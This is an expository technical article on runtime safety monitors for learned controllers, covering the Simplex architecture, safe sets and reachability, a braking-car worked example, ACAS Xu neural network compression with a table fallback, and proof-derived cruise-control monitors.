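# Explicit Runtime Monitors for Learned Controllers and the Sets They Check

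## What a runtime monitor checks, and why the check is about sets

A controller is the part of a machine or program that selects the next action, such as how far to turn a rudder, how hard to brake, or which command to send to another program. A learned controller, usually a neural network, is trained to select actions rather than given rules written by an engineer. An explicit runtime monitor is a separate component that tests a written safety property while the system runs and triggers an intervention when the test fails. The intervention may replace the learned controller's action with one from a simpler, trusted controller, or change the action just enough to keep it safe.

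A runtime monitor usually checks whether the controller's next action would take the system out of a set of safe states. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. Engineers work out which states still leave a way to stay safe, and only those belong to the set. This excludes crashes and also states that lead to a crash whatever the controller does, because a monitor that reacted only to crashes would react too late.

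### Why testing and advance proof fall short

Engineers usually gain confidence in a controller by testing it or proving it correct before it goes into service. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that hold learning systems to formal rules, points out that testing can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. Testing falls furthest short where safety standards are strictest. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers in commercial aviation must account for every failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to log a billion hours.

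A safety proof would cover every case at once, but it needs a description of the controller that a person or a program can reason about. Könighofer and colleagues note that a learning system's behaviour is not known in advance and is often partly random. Hobbs and colleagues mention several attempts to build neural network controllers with a proof of safety, but judge that the complexity and changeability of such systems often rule out a rigorous guarantee. Such a proof would also no longer hold each time someone retrained the network.

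Engineers can prove that a monitor and its fallback keep the system safe whatever the learned controller proposes, without analysing the learned controller. The proof gets no harder as the network grows, and it still holds if the network is replaced. Hobbs and colleagues want a monitor to supplement, not replace, the confidence that engineers already have in the main controller. They advise against a monitor where a simple controller would do the job, because the extra machinery costs money, can fail and gives an attacker more to target.

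Most tools for checking programs at runtime read the record of events so far and react once it starts to violate the specification. Könighofer and colleagues observe that this may be too late for a physical system. For example, a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall has not yet broken a rule, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore needs to work out what can happen next. It also needs to finish its calculation before the next action is due, because the physical system keeps moving while it computes.

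### The Simplex architecture

The standard arrangement, the Simplex architecture, predates the current wave of machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described it as a way to help factories and armed forces that kept outdated software because they were afraid to change it. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a research department demonstrates a better process on a pilot plant, but the factory never adopts it because the last attempt to modify the control code stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The usual defence against computer faults, running several machines and taking a majority vote, did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgraded one machine out of three, the other two outvoted it and the improvement had no effect, while upgrading two meant that a bug in the new version would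 win the vote.

Sha and colleagues gave up the requirement that redundant components agree. A new controller could behave differently from the old one as long as the plant stayed within stated limits, and a trusted safety controller stood by in case the plant left them. They sorted the plant's states into operational states, which the application needs, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless the controller keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. They reported that the audience could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

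Seto, Krogh, Sha and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, worked through the control questions and applied the architecture to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gave the general rule behind the architecture. Often nobody can tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but it may still be possible to check whether the resulting state lies within the region where a simple controller can stabilise the system. If it does, the command may run. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. The aircraft should fly only where the secondary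 controller could keep it stable.

In the version for machine learning, the learned controller reads the state and proposes an action, which the monitor tests. An action that passes goes to the machine unchanged; otherwise, the backup controller supplies a different one. The monitor and this intervention together make up a safety filter. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes such a system for deep neural networks, in which the monitor observes the physical state, the network's behaviour, or both.

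The untrusted controller need not be a program. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters monitors a human pilot. It continually compares a predicted trajectory with a map of the terrain, and when the two touch, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. On 5 May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* quotes the student, who remembered beginning the turn and then waking to the instructor's calls of "recover"; the system had already started the manoeuvre. It was the fourth such rescue, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, and it followed a test programme with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failure. Lockheed Martin,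 the manufacturer, reports in *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The US Navy will begin to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### From a safety property to a safe set

A program can test a safety property only if someone has written the property as a formula. Hobbs and colleagues use inequalities of the form φ(x) ≥ 0, where the function φ maps the state x to a single number. If two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, φ(x) is the distance between them minus 30. The states that satisfy every such inequality form the constraint set, so a system in one of these states violates none of these properties at that moment.

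The property has to hold over a whole run, so engineers borrow two terms from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. "Always p" is true if p holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later moment. A monitor can refute "always p" as soon as it observes a moment when p is false, but it can't refute "eventually p" from any finite observation, because p may still become true later. Adding a deadline makes failure detectable. If one signal must follow another within five time steps, the rule is broken once five steps pass without the second signal. The core requirement on a safety filter is always φ(x) ≥ 0.

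A system in the constraint set satisfies every inequality now but may have no way to keep satisfying them. Hobbs and colleagues show this with a body that moves in a straight line towards an obstacle, such as a car heading for a wall. The wall is at position 0. The car's position x₁ is negative, so the distance left is −x₁, and its speed towards the wall is x₂. The controller sets the acceleration u between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). The safety property is −x₁ ≥ 0, meaning the car must not go past the wall.

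Whether the car can comply depends on its stopping distance. At full braking the speed falls by 1 every second, so a car at speed x₂ needs x₂ seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is x₂/2, and it therefore covers x₂²/2. It stops in time exactly when the distance left is at least as long:

−x₁ ≥ x₂²/2

Doubling both sides and collecting the terms gives a function whose sign settles the matter:

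h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0

This holds for x₂ > 0. If the car is standing still or rolling away from the wall, it needs no stopping distance, so h(x) = −x₁.

When the car is 8 units from the wall, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is 4. At speed 3, in state (−8, 3), it needs 4.5 units to stop, and h = 16 − 9 = 7. At speed 5, in state (−8, 5), it needs 12.5 units, and h = 16 − 25 = −9. In the second state the car has not hit anything yet, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall at speed 3. φ is 8 in both states, so a monitor that tested only the safety property could not distinguish them.

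The region h ≥ 0 is useful because a car inside it can stay inside it. Control theorists call a set forward invariant under a control law if every run that starts in the set stays in it. The region h ≥ 0 is forward invariant under full braking because, while the car approaches the wall, h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u), which is zero at full braking and negative for any other action. Full braking therefore keeps h constant until the car stops.

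A safe set is a subset of the constraint set that is forward invariant under some allowed control law, so it depends on the control law as well as the system. If the car's backup controller brakes at only half strength, the stopping distance doubles to x₂² and the safe set shrinks to −x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0. The state (−8, 3) then lies outside the set, because the car needs 9 units to stop and has 8. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any allowed control law can achieve. For the car, it is the region h ≥ 0 under full braking, since no allowed action stops the car sooner. If a monitor tested for the viability kernel while its backup braked at half strength, it would pass states from which the backup could not recover, so the monitor has to test for a set that its own backup can keep the car inside.

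### Which way a set may be wrong

The example is simple enough for h to have a short formula. For an aircraft or a walking robot, engineers search for a suitable function with optimisation software, or solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equations numerically on a grid, and they usually end up with an approximation. Whether the monitor's guarantee still holds depends on the direction of the approximation's error.

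The same holds for predictions. The forward reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given time, or over an interval, given a known starting state or set of states and any inputs and disturbances the model allows. If the backup controller is already in control, only the disturbances vary. Suppose the car's full braking strength on a wet road is between 0.8 and 1. From (−8, 3.8) it then needs between 7.22 and 9.03 units to stop. A single simulation with a braking strength of 1 ends 0.78 units short of the wall, but the reachable set extends past it. Engineers can rarely compute such a set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a simpler shape such as a box that contains the whole set. If the box touches nothing unsafe, neither does the true set.

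A backward reachable set contains the states from which the system can reach a given target within a given time. When the target is the unsafe states, the useful version contains the states from which the system may reach them whatever the controller does. In the braking example, these are the states with h below 0, and removing them from the constraint set leaves the viability kernel. When the target is a safe state, such as a standstill, the useful version contains the states from which the backup controller reaches it without violating a constraint on the way.

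| Set | Sound error | Result of the opposite error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe set or viability kernel | Too small (under-approximation) | The monitor passes states with no way out |
| Forward reachable set | Too large (over-approximation) | The monitor overlooks a possible collision |
| States from which a violation is unavoidable | Too large | The monitor treats doomed states as safe |
| States from which the backup recovers | Too small | The monitor relies on recoveries that fail |

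An under-approximation of a safe set need not be forward invariant. Hobbs and colleagues allow the monitor to use any smaller set inside a safe set for its test, provided the backup controller keeps the system within the safe set. During a recovery, the state may drift out of the smaller set into the buffer between the two.

When a monitor errs on the sound side, the result is a false alarm, an intervention in a situation that was in fact safe. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study to determine which pull-ups are needless, pilots dived at the ground from many angles and speeds and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The resulting threshold was 1.5 seconds. If a recovery begins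 with less time than that to spare, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery does not get in the pilot's way.

### Region-based and trajectory-based checks

The word "explicit" has two meanings in this field. An explicit monitor is a distinct component with a written property, as opposed to caution that a network learned in training. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues apply the word to the safe set instead. A safe set is explicit if engineers have written it down in advance, as with h(x) ≥ 0, and implicit if the monitor has no such formula and simulates the backup controller to determine whether a state is safe. Auto GCAS is therefore an explicit monitor with an implicit safe set. The tutorial's alternative terms, region-based and trajectory-based, avoid this ambiguity.

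A region-based monitor uses a model to predict the state that the proposed action would lead to, then tests whether that state lies in the stored safe set. If it does, the monitor passes the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The monitor has to test the next state because an action can take the system out of the safe set even when the current state is safe. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and a car is at (−8, 3.9), where h is 0.79 and the current state is therefore safe. A tenth of a second of full throttle would take the car to (−7.605, 4.0), where h is −0.79 and nothing can prevent a crash, so the monitor rejects full throttle. Coasting would take the car to (−7.61, 3.9), where h is 0.01, so the monitor allows it. At the step after coasting, the monitor will pass only actions very close to full braking.

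The June 2022 preprint of the tutorial appears to state its switching rule backwards. As printed, formula (23) activates the backup controller when h(x) ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive margin. This would brake the car while it was comfortably safe and return control to the learned controller at the edge of the safe set. According to the surrounding explanation, the backup should start when h(x) falls to ε or below. Formula (24), the trajectory-based counterpart, has the same problem. It activates the backup when the requirements for a good recovery are met, but it should do so when one of them fails. The step-by-step algorithms later in the tutorial state the conditions in the right direction.

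A trajectory-based check also begins with the predicted next state, but has no stored region to compare it with. Instead, the monitor simulates the backup controller from that state for a fixed time, called the horizon. It passes the action if every simulated state satisfies the constraints and the last one lies in a backup set, a small safe set that is easy to identify. For a car, the backup set can contain the states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall or moving away from it. Hobbs and colleagues also mention circles in which an aircraft can loiter and orbits in which a spacecraft can coast. In temporal logic terms, the recovery must always respect the constraints and must eventually reach the backup set, with the end of the horizon as the deadline.

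For the car at (−8, 3.9), the simulation gives the same verdicts as the formula. Full braking would stop the car 0.005 units before the wall if it first coasted for a moment, but 0.395 units past the wall if it first applied full throttle for a moment. Hobbs and colleagues ran both checks on this system with a controller that constantly commanded full throttle, and the two filters behaved almost identically.

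The agreement depends on the horizon. If the monitor simulates only 3 seconds, a car at speed 3.9 is still moving at 0.9 when the simulation ends, so it has not reached the backup set and the monitor rejects the action. The same would happen at every speed above 3, however far away the wall was. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) raises this as a general objection to trajectory-based filters, because the region they certify depends on the chosen backup and horizon, and in general no formula describes it. The paper favours directly computing regions that stay invariant under all permitted disturbances. For linear systems, whose equations contain no products or powers of the state, efficient methods exist for finding such regions as ellipsoids.

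That remedy works less well outside linear systems. Hobbs and colleagues find that methods for computing safe sets in advance do not generally scale to complex systems with many state variables, and that the resulting sets may be far smaller than the largest one possible. Simulating one recovery is usually still feasible for such systems. It also adapts more easily to change, because a new obstacle or a heavier load requires updating the simulation rather than computing a new safe set. When an explicit safe set is available, checking it during operation takes little computation, and engineers have more choice in how to intervene. For example, they can use a control barrier function, a function like h that limits how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe set. The filter can then adjust the proposed action slightly instead of switching to the backup.

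In practice the approaches mix. A trajectory-based check always needs some region computed beforehand, even if it is only the backup set, and a larger region allows a shorter simulation. If the car's backup set were the whole region h ≥ 0, the simulation would shrink to a single point and the check would be region-based. Keeping simulations short is worth some effort because model errors and measurement noise can distort a prediction more the further ahead it runs. The simulation also tests only a finite number of moments, so a trajectory could leave the constraint set between two of them. To prevent this from going undetected, designers use smaller time steps or shrink the constraint set enough to cover any motion between steps.

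## Aircraft collision avoidance: a neural network with a stored list of regions where it may not be used

A region-based check is simpler when the backup controller can take over in any state, because the monitor need not predict where the next action will lead. ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, allows such a check. It normally looks up its advice in large tables, which aviation authorities have recognised as a standard. Researchers have trained neural networks that imitate the tables using much less memory, but they do so imperfectly. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hybrid that uses the networks where they have been proved to agree with the tables, and the tables everywhere else.

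### What ACAS Xu computes

ACAS Xu gives the aircraft that carries it a new advisory every second. The advisory depends on six numbers that describe the encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft
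- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation

It also depends on the previous advisory, which is one of five: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn.

To build the tables, the designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory can lead to several next states with known probabilities. They penalised collisions and, with lower priority, disruptive alerts. An optimisation program then computed the expected penalty for every advisory at every point on a grid of states. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest grid points and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

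Each extra input multiplies the number of grid points, so the tables are very large. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw output of the optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it out by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 GB and needs at least 4 GB of working memory, while a current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB.

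The best-known compressed version consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine intervals of τ. Each network takes the other five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 units, for a total of 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks take up 2.4 MB. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives about 3 MB. Damour and colleagues give 150 MB for the same networks, which is inconsistent with this parameter count.

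Researchers usually test the networks against ten safety rules, for example that an intruder approaching from the left should trigger a strong right turn. According to *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), 36 of the 45 networks break at least one rule that applies to them. The paper adds a stage that corrects a network's output at runtime whenever it breaks a rule, and with this stage all 36 satisfied their applicable rules. Damour and colleagues object that nobody has linked the ten rules to the official standard for collision avoidance, so a network could satisfy them all and still give bad advice elsewhere. They therefore used the tables themselves as the specification.

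### Checking the network box by box

A computer can compare a network with a table at every grid point, but an aircraft is almost always between grid points. Damour and colleagues therefore divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. They considered only encounters with τ = 0, where the aircraft have no vertical separation left, and fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. This left three inputs, ρ, θ and ψ, and 304,000 boxes.

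For each box b, they tested whether every advisory that the network can give somewhere in the box is also one that the table can give there:

advisories_network(b) ⊆ advisories_table(b)

If the table gives "clear of conflict" throughout a box, the box fails when the network gives "weak left" at any point inside it. If the table gives "clear of conflict" at some corners and "weak left" at others, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box.

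In 87% of the boxes, the table has a single advisory, so a network that passes the test there matches the table exactly. In the other 13%, a network can pass and still differ from the table, because the test accepts any advisory that the table gives at a corner, and interpolation can produce a different one in the middle. Suppose the costs of "strong left", "weak left" and "clear of conflict" are 0, 3 and 10 at one grid point and 10, 3 and 0 at the next. Halfway between them the costs are 5, 3 and 5, so the table gives "weak left", although neither grid point does. A network that gives "strong left" at the halfway point still passes. Damour and colleagues say the hybrid's outputs are exactly the same as the table's, which is too strong a claim for these boxes.

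The test requires a program to find every advisory the network can give in a box that contains infinitely many points. These advisories form a reachable set of the network's outputs rather than of the aircraft's states. Damour and colleagues first over-approximated this set with a tool called DeepPoly.

DeepPoly follows the whole box through the network layer by layer, keeping linear lower and upper bounds for each unit. Each unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which linear bounds can track exactly. It then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the sum has the same sign throughout the box, ReLU is a straight line there and DeepPoly adds no error at this step. If the sum ranges from −1 to 1, ReLU bends at 0, and DeepPoly's upper bound is a straight line from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end. When the sum is 0, the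 true output is 0, but the bound allows anything up to 0.5. This excess can build up from layer to layer.

The analysis is sound, so a box passes only if the bounds show that every forbidden advisory always has a higher cost than some allowed one. Otherwise DeepPoly returns "unknown", because the network may actually issue a forbidden advisory or the bounds may just be too loose to rule it out. DeepPoly worked well where the advisories had very different costs. It often returned "unknown" where the costs were close, mainly in situations where ACAS Xu orders a turn.

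Damour and colleagues passed the undecided boxes to two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet. An exact solver assumes that a ReLU is on the positive or negative side of its bend and works through the consequences of each case. Once it has fixed the side for every unit, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but the solver can discard most of them early because many units never cross their bend within a small box. It eventually either finds a point with a forbidden advisory or proves that none exists. Exact checking is NP-hard, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, a presentation on DeepPoly and a faster successor, so no known method is quick on every network.

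DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes to check all the boxes, depending on the network, or about 3 milliseconds per box. The exact solvers then took between 48 and 63 hours for the remainder. Engineers could skip this second pass without any loss of safety by treating every undecided box as a failure. The system would then use the table in some boxes where the network was fine. These false alarms would only take up memory, whereas in other systems a false alarm may interrupt a pilot or a mission.

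The system stores a list of the failed boxes together with the part of the table that covers them, which the paper calls the safety net. In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current state. If that box is on the list, the advisory comes from the stored part of the table; otherwise it comes from the network. The check module is the monitor, and the stored part of the table is the backup controller.

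The monitor for the braking car had to test the next state because a car needs distance to stop, but ACAS Xu's check module can test the current state because the property concerns only the advisory for this second, and the table can immediately supply a correct one. For the same reason, the boxes where the network may act do not have to form a forward invariant set, so the aircraft can fly in and out of them.

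### How long the list is

Each box on the list takes 24 bytes because it is stored as two opposite corners, each with three four-byte coordinates. Damour and colleagues report that the failed boxes take up 974 kB for the older networks, which works out to about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. They also trained two new kinds of network, one with six hidden layers of 50 units and one whose layers narrow from 128 units to 16. The paper's text gives 4.1 kB and 4.0 kB for these, or about 170 boxes each.

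The equal-width network has the same shape as the older ones, so its shape cannot explain the improvement. Damour and colleagues trained on the whole table and encouraged overfitting, because the network never has to handle a case outside the table. The older networks were also at a disadvantage in this comparison because their makers had trained them on an early version of the ACAS Xu tables.

Other accounts give much longer lists. Christensen and colleagues cite the same 2021 study for lists of 162 kB and 39 kB, and for networks that agree with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. Pagetti (2023), one of the study's authors, reports new results on the same 304,000 boxes in the presentation *CertifAI*. The results cover the older networks and three sets labeled "adversarial", "corner" and "deellip". The last label appears to refer to deel-lip, a software library for networks whose output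 cannot change too sharply.

| Networks | Source | Storage | Failed boxes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | Damour and colleagues | 974 kB | about 40,600 | 13% |
| Equal-width | Damour and colleagues | 4.1 kB | about 170 | under 0.1% |
| Narrowing | Damour and colleagues | 4.0 kB | about 170 | under 0.1% |
| Equal-width | Christensen and colleagues | 162 kB | 6,750 | 2.2% |
| Narrowing | Christensen and colleagues | 39 kB | 1,625 | 0.5% |
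| Older | Pagetti | not given | 49,330 | 16% |
| "Adversarial" | Pagetti | not given | 17,977 | 6% |
| "Corner" | Pagetti | not given | 31,788 | 10% |
| "Deellip" | Pagetti | not given | about 24,000 | 8% |

The figure of 170 looks doubtful, since even the best of the later networks failed in about a hundred times as many boxes. The storage figures are also slightly too low, because 24 bytes hold only the corners of a box and leave no room for the advice inside it.

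The fixed speeds matter more, because a guarantee for every encounter needs boxes for every speed. Damour and colleagues justify the chosen speeds by saying that they are the worst case "most of the time", and that the table gives similar advice for slower aircraft. Covering every speed multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million. (The 2021 paper gives 36,784 million, but Pagetti's success rates fit the smaller number.) Pagetti reports that verification took 3 days for the "deellip" networks and succeeded in 92.9% of these boxes, while for the "adversarial" networks it took 29 days and succeeded in 93.4%. For the older networks, the slides give an estimate of more than a year.

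Even at 93.4%, about 2.4 million boxes fail. A five-dimensional box needs 40 bytes in the same format, so the list would take up 97 MB, about 40 times as much as a set of 45 networks. Replacing the corner coordinates with a four-byte box number would reduce this to about 10 MB. Both lists are far smaller than 4 GB, but they cover only encounters with τ = 0.

### Points instead of boxes

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed a variant that needs no formal verification tools. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) introduced a table that stores only the individual points where the networks fail. The DLR team's 2026 paper applies the idea to HCAS, which gives turn advice, and VCAS, which gives climb and descent advice. Both are simplified, open-source relatives of the real systems. The grid is finite, so the team ran each network on every point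 and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

For HCAS, the networks were right at 99.65% of the points, and the networks and table together take up 4.76 MB. For VCAS, the networks were right at 97.77%, but the total is 222.83 MB, nearly all of it for the table. The table is this large mainly because its data format uses about 280 bytes per stored point when 17 would be enough. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MB. The system has one second to produce an answer, and it takes less than 60 microseconds on a desktop computer.

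The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the actual state to the nearest grid point and gives the advisory for that point, whereas the original tables interpolate. The HCAS grid has one direction every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 700 feet to one side at a distance of 9,000 feet. The box method covers the space between the grid points but takes days of computation.

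Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GB that the full tables need, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems, with 2.15 million and 36.5 million grid points respectively. An array storing the number of the correct advisory in one byte per point would give exactly the same answers in about 2 MB for HCAS and 35 MB for VCAS, without a neural network. The networks could save memory only in the full system, which they estimate has 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu. They also warn against reading the sizes they report as estimates for a certified product.

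### Agreement with the table does not rule out collisions

A hybrid controller that agrees with the table also repeats the table's mistakes. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues looked for such mistakes in ACAS Xa, the sister system that tells airliner pilots to climb or descend, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They worked with the system's developers and defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. No table can prevent every near collision, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude may already be too close for any manoeuvre to keep them apart. Such aircraft are outside the viability kernel.

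For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues derived a safe region, the set of encounters in which a pilot who follows that advisory will avoid a near mid-air collision. They assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. They also assumed that the pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then accelerates up or down with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft reaches the advised rate.

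Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, about 8.04 feet per second squared, it reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds and gains 25²/(2 × 8.04) ≈ 39 feet less than it would in an instant climb. If an intruder at the same altitude will come within 500 feet horizontally in 10 seconds, a pilot who reacts at once gains 250 − 39 = 211 feet by then, which is enough height to avoid it, but a pilot who first flies level for 5 seconds gains only 125 − 39 = 86 feet, which is too little. The actual model is stricter because it includes the possibility that the pilot drifts the wrong way during the delay.

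Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that an aircraft following the advisory in its safe region avoids a near mid-air collision. They compared the regions with the advisories in the table, which combines two sub-tables with about 700,000 and 38 million points. They proved parts of the table safe. In other parts they found counterexamples, which they passed on to the developers.

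A counterexample does not always mean a collision, because the system can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) accounts for these later advisories by defining "safeable" regions, in which the current advisory is either already safe or can still be made safe by a later change.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used these regions to test neural networks directly. They trained nine networks on a simplified vertical system and used Reluplex to check whether a network ever gives an advisory outside its safeable region when a better one is available. Reluplex can handle only straight boundaries, so they enlarged the unsafe regions slightly to straighten the edges. They ran 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found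 3,957 counterexamples. In most, the network advised "clear of conflict", and for the networks that apply after a "clear of conflict" advisory, the counterexamples clustered around 7 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The count does not distinguish errors the networks introduced when compressing their table from errors they copied from it, and the hybrid design would remove only the first kind.

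Other researchers have studied the complete loop, in which an advisory changes the aircraft's path and the new position leads to the next advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions and found that the older networks can allow them, even under assumptions that favour the system. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved the loop safe with the simplified open-source networks. Such a proof covers whether aircraft collide, which is what matters most to passengers and regulators, but it depends on assumptions about how both aircraft will move. The box test needs no such assumptions because it compares two functions of the same inputs.

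The safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues have explicit formulas, so a runtime monitor could also use them to test quickly whether the proposed advisory is safe for the current encounter. The monitor would catch mistakes in the table as well as in the network, as long as the intruder flew straight.

### The standard for machine learning in aircraft

Damour and colleagues designed the hybrid with certification in mind. Existing rules for aircraft software require engineers to trace the code back to written requirements, which they cannot do for the weights of a trained network. With the hybrid, they can use the tables as the requirement and the box-by-box proof as evidence. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops this into a structured argument based on a standard that was still in preparation. Gabreau and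 colleagues cautioned that parts of the argument might have to change once the standard was final.

That standard has still not been published. It has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983, because the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International are writing it together, in a committee they set up in 2019. EUROCAE opened a draft for comments in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. A companion report with use cases was originally due in the second quarter of 2026 and is now planned for June 2027. A report on how far the standard can cover reinforcement learning is planned for the same month.

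## Cruise control: monitors derived from a mathematical proof

An engineer can easily make a mistake when turning a proof such as that of Jeannin and colleagues into a runtime test by hand. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives the test automatically and proves it correct. Cruise control is a convenient example because the calculation is short.

### When a car may accelerate

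A car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The state is the gap between them and the closing speed v, the rate at which the gap shrinks. At least once every T seconds, a learned controller chooses between braking, which lowers v at rate B, and accelerating, which raises v at rate A. Braking is always acceptable, so the monitor only checks decisions to accelerate.

In the worst case, the car accelerates for the full period T and then has to brake. While it accelerates, the gap shrinks by

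d = A·T²/2 + v·T

and the closing speed rises to v + A·T. Braking from that speed uses up another (v + A·T)²/(2B), which equals v²/(2B) + (A/B)·d. The gap has to cover both distances, so the controller may accelerate only if

gap ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·T²/2 + v·T)

With v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, v²/(2B) is 10 m, d is 1.01 m and A/B + 1 is 1.4, so the car needs a gap of about 11.4 m to accelerate safely. At 11 m it can still avoid a collision if it brakes now, but not if it first accelerates for a tenth of a second.

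The test protects the car for a drive of any length because the inequality gap ≥ v²/(2B) holds after every cycle if it holds at the start. While the car brakes, each metre it gains on the car ahead shortens both the gap and the braking distance by one metre, so the difference between them stays the same. While the car accelerates, the difference shrinks, but the test guarantees that it is still at least zero when the period ends. The difference is therefore at least zero at every earlier moment, so the guarantee also holds if the controller runs early. Since v²/(2B) is never negative, the gap is never negative, and the cars never collide.

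The inequality therefore describes a forward invariant set, and with B = 1 it is the safe set of the car that approached a wall. That car was 8 units from the wall at speed 3.9. With A = B = 1 and T = 0.1, the acceleration test requires 8.395 units, so it rejects full throttle. The region-based monitor did the same after predicting the next state, but the formula already includes that prediction. The proof covers every state, every number of cycles and all positive values of A, B and T, so nobody has to compute a reachable set for the car.

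### From the proof to a monitor

A computer can check this argument if someone writes it in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix decisions with continuous motion. One cycle of the car looks like this:

(a := −B ∪ (?test; a := A)); t := 0; {gap′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T, v ≥ 0}

The sign ∪ stands for a free choice, and ?test lets the program continue only if the acceleration test holds. The braces contain the motion, which lasts at most T seconds. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the same model for a train that must stop before a given point. In this logic, [α]P means that P holds after every run of program α, so the safety claim is

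gap ≥ v²/(2B) → [cycle*] gap ≥ 0

where the asterisk stands for any number of repetitions. KeYmaera X, the successor of the prover that Jeannin and colleagues used, helps a person build the proof and checks every step. The program leaves the choice between braking and accelerating open, so the proof covers any controller that respects the test.

To build a monitor, Mitsch and Platzer use the logic's other operator. The formula ⟨α⟩P means that at least one run of α ends with P true. They use the prover to try to show that some run of the model leads from the old values of the variables to the new ones. Whether such a run exists depends on the values, so the prover cannot show this in general. It reduces the claim to arithmetic, and the part it cannot prove becomes the monitor. During the drive, a program inserts measured values into the monitor. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study on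 self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime.

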